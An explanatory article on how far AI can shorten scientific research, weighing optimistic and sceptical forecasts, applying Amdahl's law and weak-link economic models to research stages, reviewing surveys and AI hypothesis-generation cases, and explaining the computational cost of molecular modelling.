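# How far AI can speed up slow science, and whether breakthroughs need long human research

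## The dispute over how fast AI could make science

Many scientific problems take decades to solve. Since about 2024, economists, scientists and the heads of AI companies have argued over how much of that time artificial intelligence (AI) could save. Some expect a century's worth of progress in biology within ten years, while others expect no large change to science in that period. The argument is about systems that read papers, propose hypotheses, write code and design experiments, and increasingly also about AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal using software tools.

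By late 2026 both camps had new evidence. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move that mathematicians had worked on for about a century. It took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, and in October the company published answers to hundreds of other open problems. New drugs and materials still take years. As of November, the US Food and Drug Administration had not yet approved any drug from the biotech firms built around AI, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. The two camps disagree about how much of this gap exists because a computer can check a proof line by line while a drug has to be tested in patients, and about whether the gap will last.

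### Bottlenecks, serial steps and throughput

A bottleneck is the stage of a research programme that sets its pace, so speeding up the other stages helps little. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports an example from Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. It takes about twelve years to bring a finished drug candidate to approval. Roughly 40% of that time goes on handling information and running operations, and the rest on cell models, animal tests and human trials. If AI cut the 40% to nothing, about seven years would remain. However capable the AI, the speed-up (the calendar time to a stated result without AI divided by the calendar time with it) would then be about 1.7.

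Adding workers speeds up parallel tasks, which can be done at the same time, but not serial tasks, which each need the result of the one before. A laboratory with a thousand incubators can grow a thousand cell cultures in a week, but each culture still takes the full week.

Throughput, the number of items produced per unit of time, can rise without any single result arriving sooner. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has supplied more than 200 million structures, an immense gain in throughput. Whether this brings a particular medicine to patients sooner depends on every step after the structure is predicted.

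AlphaFold does one part of molecular modelling, which means computing the structure, energy or motion of molecules instead of measuring them. A chemist might use such modelling to predict whether a candidate drug will bind to its target protein, or whether a new material will hold together when heated. A computer can compare ten thousand candidates in parallel, but it has to follow the motion of one molecule serially, because it calculates each tiny step from the positions of the atoms in the previous one.

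### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei guessed that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026.

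Amodei does not treat intelligence as sufficient. He borrows a notion from economics, marginal returns, and asks how much extra intelligence helps when the other inputs stay as they are. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can run short in this way or set a limit:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments must follow one another;
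- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, which makes chaotic systems hard for anyone to predict;
- human constraints, such as trial regulations and people's habits;
- physical laws.

Some of these limits loosen with time. AI might, for instance, devise a test in cells that replaces a study in animals.

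His case for a tenfold gain rests on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could pursue many at once.

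CRISPR is good evidence that a valuable idea can lie unused for years, but weaker evidence of how fast discoveries could come. Amodei chose his cases from among the successes, and years that seem in hindsight to have lacked only an idea may have been spent on work that made the idea possible. People who make several discoveries also tend to have the best-equipped laboratories. Amodei holds that most medical advances follow once the tools exist, but Dave Ricks, who heads the drug company Eli Lilly, disagrees. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, by Kalinic, quotes Ricks's reply that randomised human proof is "the long pole in the tent". Amodei answers that trials run long mainly because most drugs barely work. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which had a large effect, in nine months.

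Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both mean a rate at least a hundred times the present one. A decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, while a single year leaves time for hardly any. The headline number is therefore largely a forecast of throughput, and experiments that must be done in sequence still limit how soon any one result can come.

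Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument for why AI would stay at roughly the level of the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he expects this to affect science less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns.

Amodei has not lowered the forecast since. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 he conceded AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research. In August he repeated the tenfold figure and said he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. By November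 he was telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

His predicted date has barely changed. In 2024 he wrote of 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which means 2031 to 2036. But he has dropped the essay's qualifications that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The November remark came in a video made to sell shares, so it deserves some skepticism.

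### Doubts about the size of the effect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, gives a far smaller estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated how much AI would add to the economy by taking over or assisting with existing tasks. He found that over ten years it would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.55%, and GDP by at most 0.90%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare these figures with Amodei's and point out that Acemoglu excluded science from his estimate. He did so because large scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

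Acemoglu's 0.55% estimate is therefore not evidence that science will stay slow, because he assumed that it would. The LessWrong post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this objection and adds that the channel he left out, AI speeding up science, probably has the largest potential. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how large that effect would be.

Acemoglu has changed his view a little. In June 2026 he kept his 0.55% figure. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that huge productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at essentially all tasks. He doubted that it was near, partly because current models fail to connect distant ideas. The autumn's proofs are evidence against that reason. In October he put the gain at about 1.5% of GDP over ten years, according to Business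 Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. This is above his original bound but still, in his words, "not a revolution". Also in October, in posts collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he agreed that AI is potentially very important and transformative.

Chad Jones, the growth economist whom Agrawal and colleagues present as Acemoglu's opposite, has changed his emphasis. He had explored a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to perhaps 10% a year. His newer work with Tonetti, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, treats tasks as links in a chain, where the slowest-improving ones hold back the rest. Growth still accelerates in this model, but output is only 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. These figures cover the whole economy, and a single branch of science could do much better or worse.

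In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more research output means more progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. One such measure is the age of the work that wins Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90% of the prizewinning discoveries were from the preceding 20 years; by 2015, 50% were.

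AI could slow science by making papers easier to produce. Scientists can read only so many papers in a year, so as the number grows, they rely on work that is already widely cited. Unfamiliar ideas go unread, and authors who understand this write safer papers, which universities reward them for by counting publications. Narayanan and Kapoor compare adding more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. They also worry about errors, having found machine-learning mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another of their concerns is that bad theories can produce good predictions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their forecasts of the planets accurate by adding small circles to the orbits, and further gains in accuracy would not have shown them that the planets orbit the Sun.

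The two authors admit that the evidence for a slowdown is stronger for progress per researcher than for total progress. One of their measures, which uses citations to find disruptive papers, does not identify AlphaFold as disruptive, even though its makers won a Nobel Prize. Their argument is a strong reason not to judge AI's effect by counting papers, but it does not provide an estimate of the rate of progress.

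Narayanan and Kapoor have made only minor wording changes to their essay since July 2025. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it deals with the models of that month, whereas people like Amodei were describing much stronger ones. Later evidence is mixed. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but the range of topics studied narrows by nearly 5%. Some mathematicians say that OpenAI's hundreds of papers gave them no surprising ideas, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor feared. But answering a question that a field has pursued for decades does more than add to the number of papers.

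### Three questions under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions, one of which is how much of the work is thinking. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy (2025) expects dramatic gains where the pace depends on thought or routine automation, modest gains in mixed work and very little at truly physical bottlenecks. In the Manhattan Project, Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the cost, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%, by a historian's count in News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*. These shares measure cost rather than time, though, and a cheap stage can delay all the expensive ones that follow.

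People who agree that a problem is nearly all thought may still disagree about whether the thinking can be hurried. One view is that it needs continuity, with the same mind staying on the problem for years without a break or a handover. The opposing view is that many fast copies of an AI can do the job. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* reports that about 10,000 copies worked on Navier–Stokes. Even the optimistic case in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* leaves room for doubt about speed, since it rests on more agents taking on more questions in parallel, whether or not they solve any single one much faster. Duraisamy adds that AI does best where answers are easy to check and the result is clear. In his own field, turbulence, researchers cannot always agree on what would count as progress.

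A single insight could also make much of the planned work unnecessary. Adding up the time each stage takes misses this possibility because it assumes every stage is needed. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists several ways this could happen. Thinking harder may reveal that old observations already contain the answer, or suggest a quicker test that is just as reliable, or lead to replacing one slow experiment with many rough ones run in parallel.

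The history of molecular modelling is a reason for some caution about such claims. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Will AI solve medicine?*, quote the biologist Claus Wilke on papers that made the design of new protein folds seem solved by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Both were still active areas of research in 2025.

A programme that is nine-tenths waiting gains almost nothing from faster thought, but it could shrink to a month if someone found a test that replaced the waiting. When Ricks replies to Amodei by citing how long human trials take, he is talking about the share of the work that is waiting, whereas Amodei's CRISPR story is about an idea that nobody had thought of.

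A forecaster therefore does better to take the questions one at a time, starting with those that evidence can settle most easily. The forecaster first names the result and times each stage on the way to it, which limits how much time faster thinking alone can save. The second question is whether faster calculation, here molecular modelling, brings discoveries forward. The forecaster then lists what people must still test or wait for, and examines the belief that breakthroughs need long, unbroken human work, on which the proofs of 2026 are the main evidence. The next question is how long a piece of research AI can carry through unaided. The probability of a shortcut insight comes last, because the insight's value depends on how many years of planned work are left to skip.

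## Working out the largest possible speed-up, stage by stage

A forecaster can work out the largest possible speed-up with arithmetic, before deciding how capable AI will become.

The forecaster first names a milestone specific enough that an outsider could tell when it was reached, such as "a drug that reduces liver scarring in a trial of 200 patients" rather than "progress on liver disease." The choice matters because two milestones in the same project can require very different amounts of waiting. A first laboratory result may need only a few cell cultures, but an approved drug also needs years of trials.

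The next step is to estimate when the milestone would arrive without AI. The time that similar projects took is usually a better guide than anyone's plan. If a forecaster allows ten years for something that people would have done in five, the estimated speed-up from AI will be twice what it should be.

The forecaster then lists the stages on the way to the milestone and gives each a duration in calendar time rather than hours worked, because the two can differ widely. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. If an AI did those six hours of work in a minute but the paper still waited in the same queues, the review would still take almost 17 weeks. Finally, the forecaster assigns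 each stage its own speed-up, adds up the shortened stages, and divides the original total by the new one.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic has a name from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. The formula that now carries his name works for any set of stages that follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

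Here f is the share of the original time that AI shortens, and S is the factor by which AI shortens it. Suppose analysis takes up 80% of a project and AI does it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%, of its original time, which is a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI did the analysis a thousand times faster, the speed-up would still be just under 5. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes.

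Hebenstreit and colleagues write the same idea in months instead of shares:

total research time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is waiting that more thought or labour cannot shorten with present methods, such as waiting for cells to grow or following patients over time. This version is often easier for a forecaster to use, because people who have run experiments know how many weeks a culture takes but seldom know what share of the whole project that was.

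### From three years to 3.6 months

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply their formula to an imaginary biomedical project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Thinking, which includes reading, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data and publishing, takes 24 months. Laboratory work takes the other 12, and 3 of those are fixed by biology. They then suppose that a future AI makes thinking 100 times faster and the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster. Thinking then takes about a week and the 9 months of laboratory work about eleven days, while the 3 fixed months do not change. The whole project takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10.

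The fixed part grows from 8% of the original project to 83% of the new one, so its length is the most important figure to estimate carefully. Three months is low for work on living things. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months were fixed instead, the same AI would shorten the project to about 9.4 months, a speed-up of only 3.8 times. The table shows the results for these and other speed-ups of the two kinds of work.

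| Thinking | Laboratory labour | With 3 months fixed | With 9 months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 19.5 months (1.8×) | 22.5 months (1.6×) |
| 10 times faster | 5 times faster | 7.2 months (5×) | 12 months (3×) |
| 100 times faster | no change | 12.2 months (2.9×) | 12.2 months (2.9×) |
| 100 times faster | 25 times faster | 3.6 months (10×) | 9.4 months (3.8×) |
| instant | instant | 3 months (12×) | 9 months (4×) |

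With 9 months of waiting fixed, an AI that thinks ten times faster than people gives a speed-up of 3, and one that thinks and works instantly gives 4. Two forecasters who agree about the waiting time could therefore give nearly the same date, even if they disagree completely about how capable AI will become.

The example is probably too generous because it counts ethics approval and publication as thinking, and so makes them 100 times faster, although much of the time they take is spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and that the average gap between a preprint (a paper its authors post before peer review) and the published version is 199 days. If 6 of the 24 thinking months were spent on such waits and these got no shorter, the project would take about 9.5 months, even with only 3 months fixed by biology.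 Institutions could shorten these waits, as Hebenstreit and colleagues say, but they can't make cells divide sooner. A forecaster can also avoid counting the wait between preprint and publication by choosing the preprint as the milestone.

### Where the factors of 100 and 25 come from

The formula is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. Hebenstreit and colleagues searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, and took 20 speed-up figures from 16 publications. Most of the figures fell into either a lower cluster, below 3, or an upper cluster, above 10 for laboratory work and above 50 for thinking. They took 2 as the factor for current systems and based their factors of 100 and 25 on the upper cluster. They call these choices conservative, which is true only compared with the best published cases.

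Some of those cases are very different from a research project. PaperQA2, a system that searches and summarises scientific papers, wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each. Human editors report that such an article takes them 10 to 40 hours, so the system was 75 to 300 times faster at writing a summary. This doesn't show that a scientist who spends a year coming to understand a field could do so in a day or two. At the low end, an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse data from flow cytometry, a method for counting and sorting cells, from 10–20 minutes to 5.

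The laboratory figures often measure throughput. One robotic chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than a person, who would have needed about half a day for each. But the system handled 16 samples at a time and worked around the clock, so the factor would be much smaller for a chemist who had to see each result before choosing the next experiment. Hebenstreit and colleagues make this point themselves and ask researchers to report speed and throughput separately.

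Projected gains can also be much larger than measured ones. One protein-engineering project that used automation and AI took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12. Its developers thought it could take one to two weeks if everything ran continuously. A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments remotely for its customers, reported from its own records that it could produce publishable data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but that the average time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one.

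Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior researchers to judge the factors against a biomedical study that each had led or coordinated and published in a leading journal. These studies had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project, but the share of time spent thinking was similar, at 73%. All seven who answered about designing experiments considered the factor of 100 too high. Seven of the eight said the same about forming hypotheses, and seven of eight rejected the factor of 25 for carrying out experiments. They found large gains more plausible for paperwork. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing up the results.

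All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. One wrote that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

Eight people are too few to settle anything, and in 2025 they were judging systems that did not exist yet. Their doubts about hypotheses carry less weight after a year in which AI solved famous mathematical problems, but the remark about blood samples is as strong as before. Those doubts also affect the overall speed-up less than they seem to. If AI made thinking 10 times faster instead of 100, and everything else in the original example stayed the same, the overall speed-up would fall from 10 to about 6.

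### What scientists report so far

Surveys of working scientists give a first idea of which stages have become faster. The largest recent one is in Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech. The study draws on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

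Saving 7 hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 for the scientist's own work. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI had produced, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If a quarter of the saved time goes to checking, the speed-up drops to about 1.15. Forecasters tend to leave checking out because it was not a stage in the old project. In the 36-month example, adding one month of checking would lengthen the new project from 3.6 months to 4.6 and cut the speed-up from 10 to 7.8.

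In biology, checking a prediction can require an experiment. To find out whether a predicted protein function is real, a biologist has to make the protein and test it. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says he does not expect this work to disappear as models improve, at least in the short and medium term, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of how science works.

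About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. We would expect this from Amdahl's law when the early stages speed up and the later ones do not. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A growing backlog delays some results. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI raises the number of new ideas it has each year from ten to twenty. After three years, thirty ideas are waiting, and if the laboratory takes them in order, a new one will wait three years for its turn. Because the laboratory still tests only ten a year, it gains only if it can tell which of the twenty are the best and test those first. Codreanu is optimistic that AI will help with this choice, but the survey did not measure how good the waiting hypotheses were. About half of the respondents also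 said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects, which suggests that some of the new ideas were easy to have.

The survey may overrepresent frequent users of AI, because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels. That would make the reported hours saved too high for scientists in general. It would probably inflate the backlogs too, since heavy users of AI have the most new ideas to test. The survey also relies on scientists' own reports of how they spend their time, and no one independently tracked how long their projects took.

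A study by OpenAI has the same weakness, more severely. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to have the AI's output explained, checked or revised. In an accompanying survey of about 250 of these academics, respondents said they completed research tasks almost twice as fast as they would without AI, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study. They thought coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% also said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited the tool's value.

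In the survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that they were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half thought it would come three to six years sooner with AI, which is a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2.5 times. Even people who had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT, and who believed it had doubled their own pace, mostly did not expect anything close to a tenfold gain. These are guesses, though, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

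### Weak links

Economists have built bottlenecks into models of the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many essential tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. A surplus of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. If output of every task except one became infinite, total output would equal the output of that one task.

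The model gives a formula for what happens when machines do some of the tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is those tasks' share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task compensates for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent equals 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s). This is the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with a share of costs in place of a share of time. When σ is lower, the gain is smaller because tasks are harder to replace with one another.

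Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that thinking work accounts for a third of GDP. They calculate that if AI did all of this work infinitely well, output would rise by 18%. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple. So their well-known finding of a modest gain depends a good deal on σ. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI builders to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

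Growth still accelerates in the model because each new task that machines take over removes a weak link. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the delay to growth accelerating only once the vast majority of the weak links have gone. Computers can do enormous calculations in an instant, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

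The historical data behind these numbers are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also label the numbers preliminary. For a forecaster looking at one research programme, the reasoning behind the ceiling is much more useful than the dates.

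Agrawal and colleagues apply similar thinking to science itself, but with different mathematics. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, generating an idea, designing something specific to test, and testing it. In their example, a team looks for a small molecule that will bind to a faulty protein. An idea narrows down the kind of molecule that might work, a design is a particular candidate, and a test shows whether that candidate binds. Scientific productivity is the product of the four stages' productivities:

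ω = α × β × γ × δ

Agrawal and colleagues' formula multiplies the stages together, so it has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law. If idea generation becomes 100 times more productive and testing does not change, the formula makes science 100 times more productive. Bottlenecks, which Agrawal and colleagues stress, still matter because a stage close to zero makes the whole product small.

The two kinds of model differ because they describe different quantities. The durations of successive stages add up, so the total can't be shorter than the longest stage. Some of the terms in the product are chances of success, which multiply, at least until they get near 100%. For instance, α is the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period, and β reflects how likely a combination of existing ideas is to be worth pursuing. A better idea does not make a single experiment run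 faster, but it can make that experiment more likely to work, so the team needs fewer experiments.

### A decade's hypothesis in two days

Some of the most striking claims about AI and research time compare the AI's time on one stage with people's time on all of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) opens with an example. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade with his team working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the result was published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The top one was what his team had spent years proving, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés asked Google whether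 it had seen his computer, and it had not.

The team's ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be right, and Co-Scientist did none of them, so comparing ten years with its two days, a ratio of about 1,800, overstates the speed-up. Penadés could recognise the top answer as correct only because his laboratory had already tested it. A team without that knowledge would have had five plausible explanations and years of bench work ahead. If, say, four of the ten years had gone into finding the hypothesis and six into proving it, having the answer on the first day would have cut the project to six years, a speed-up of about 1.7.

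Google DeepMind says, more cautiously than the headlines did, that the insight would have saved the team years if Penadés could have gone back in time with it. But part of the human work that the AI appeared to replace had produced the material it used. *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 showing that the pieces of DNA involved take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had this paper to work from. Penadés agreed that the clues were already in print, scattered over several publications, and credited the system with putting them together. A scientist who had asked the same system the same question at the start of the decade could not have given it that paper.

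So the system saved the time between the last clue appearing and someone seeing how the clues fit together. Saving that time can be very valuable, but nobody knows how long it would have been. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more usable figure for typical cases. Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin took hours to read the literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, which would normally take a team weeks or months. A forecaster can enter that as a very large S for a stage of a few months.

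A later case includes the preparation as well as what came afterwards. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Her laboratory had been thinking of dissolving the clusters of proteins that switch the gene on, but the remaining strategy was to stick them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. A colleague said that they had never thought of anything like it.

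Before the run, Pertl and that colleague had spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the clusters for the drug when they were the target. Without two people who knew the biology, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong question. Some weeks later Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. The surprising idea may still be right, but according to the system's second answer, a doctoral student could not test it within those limits.

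### When the bound fails

A project can speed up far more than the stage-by-stage bound allows if AI changes the list of stages. Hebenstreit and colleagues say this applies to their own estimate, which deliberately leaves out replacing experiments with computer simulation and using AI to choose experiments so that a team needs fewer.

The smallest correction is for overlap, since adding up the durations assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Teams often write the paper while the last experiments are running, or order materials before the design is final. AI may allow more overlap, for instance by preparing a complete plan for every likely result of an experiment so that the next one can begin the same day. The correct total is then the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

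Removing a fixed stage can shorten a project much more than speeding up thought any further. Suppose that, in the version of the 36-month project with 9 months fixed, 6 of those months are a study in mice. If a computer model predicted the outcome reliably enough to replace the study, the project would take about 3.4 months instead of 9.4, and the speed-up would rise from 3.8 to nearly 11. Faster thinking alone could not achieve this, because even instant thought would leave the 9 fixed months, which limit the speed-up to 4. The gain depends on whether other scientists, and in medicine regulators, accept the model's prediction in place of the study.

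AI can also reduce the number of rounds. Much of the fixed time in experimental work comes from repetition, since most attempts fail and each failure means another wait. If every attempt takes two months and has a 10% chance of success, a team that makes one attempt at a time will need ten attempts on average, or 20 months. If better ideas raise the chance to 30%, the average falls to between three and four attempts, or about 7 months, even though each experiment takes as long as before. Agrawal and colleagues' multiplication includes this gain, which Amdahl's law leaves out. The gain is largest when attempts have to be made one after another. A team that can afford to test thirty candidates side by side waits two months in either case, so better ideas mostly save it money.

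There is a little evidence that AI can raise the hit rate. Google DeepMind reports a comparison between Co-Scientist and Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Peltz chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five drugs were going to work whoever picked them, both would be among the AI's three by chance three times in ten. Larger comparisons would be more useful to a forecaster than another record for speed, but there are few so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments have still confirmed only a few AI discoveries.

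## Why molecular modelling is slow, and how AI shortens the calculation

A calculation can replace a slow experiment only if it is accurate enough to rely on and finishes in a reasonable time. This has been difficult for molecules because accurate calculations need much more computing time as a molecule grows, following a molecule's motion takes an enormous number of steps in sequence, and chemists often have a million candidates to compare. Different AI methods speed up different parts of this work, so a claim that AI has made molecular modelling a thousand times faster means little unless it is clear which part is faster.

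### The cost of accuracy

The energy of a molecule's electrons determines whether the molecule is stable, how it reacts and, if it is a drug, whether it will stick to its target. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives this energy exactly. But every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations.

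The most common method is density functional theory (DFT). It works with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, instead of tracking each electron, and its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. When chemists need a more reliable answer, they use coupled-cluster theory, which calculates how electrons avoid one another in pairs and, approximately, in threes. The computing time of the standard version grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the computing time by 2³, or 8, with DFT and by 2⁷, or 128, with coupled cluster. The table assumes that both methods take an hour on the original molecule, although coupled cluster would take longer.

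| Size of molecule | DFT | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 times larger | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 4 times larger | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 8 times larger | 3 weeks | 239 years |

Computing time grows so steeply with molecule size that a computer 128 times as fast would let a chemist apply coupled cluster to a molecule only twice as large. For some newer variants, computing time grows more slowly because they simplify the treatment of electrons that are far apart, but this loses some accuracy.

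DFT needs less computation, but part of its formula is unknown and has to be approximated. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for the exchange-correlation functional, the part of the energy that covers the quantum effects of electrons on one another. After more than 60 years of searching, chemists still choose among hundreds of approximate formulas. The faster ones use only the electron density and related quantities at each point. More accurate "hybrid" functionals add a calculation that links distant points, and the computation they need grows as the fourth power of the system's size or faster.

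For reactions that make or break bonds, chemists aim for energy errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), a standard they call chemical accuracy. The standard has to be strict because reaction rates and binding strengths depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol by a factor of about 150.

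### Half a trillion steps in sequence

Chemists simulate how molecules move using molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and calculates the forces again. Each step must cover much less time than the molecule's fastest vibrations, in which hydrogen atoms swing back and forth about once every 10 femtoseconds. (A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second.) A typical step is therefore 1 or 2 femtoseconds, while a protein can take milliseconds to fold, change shape or release a drug.

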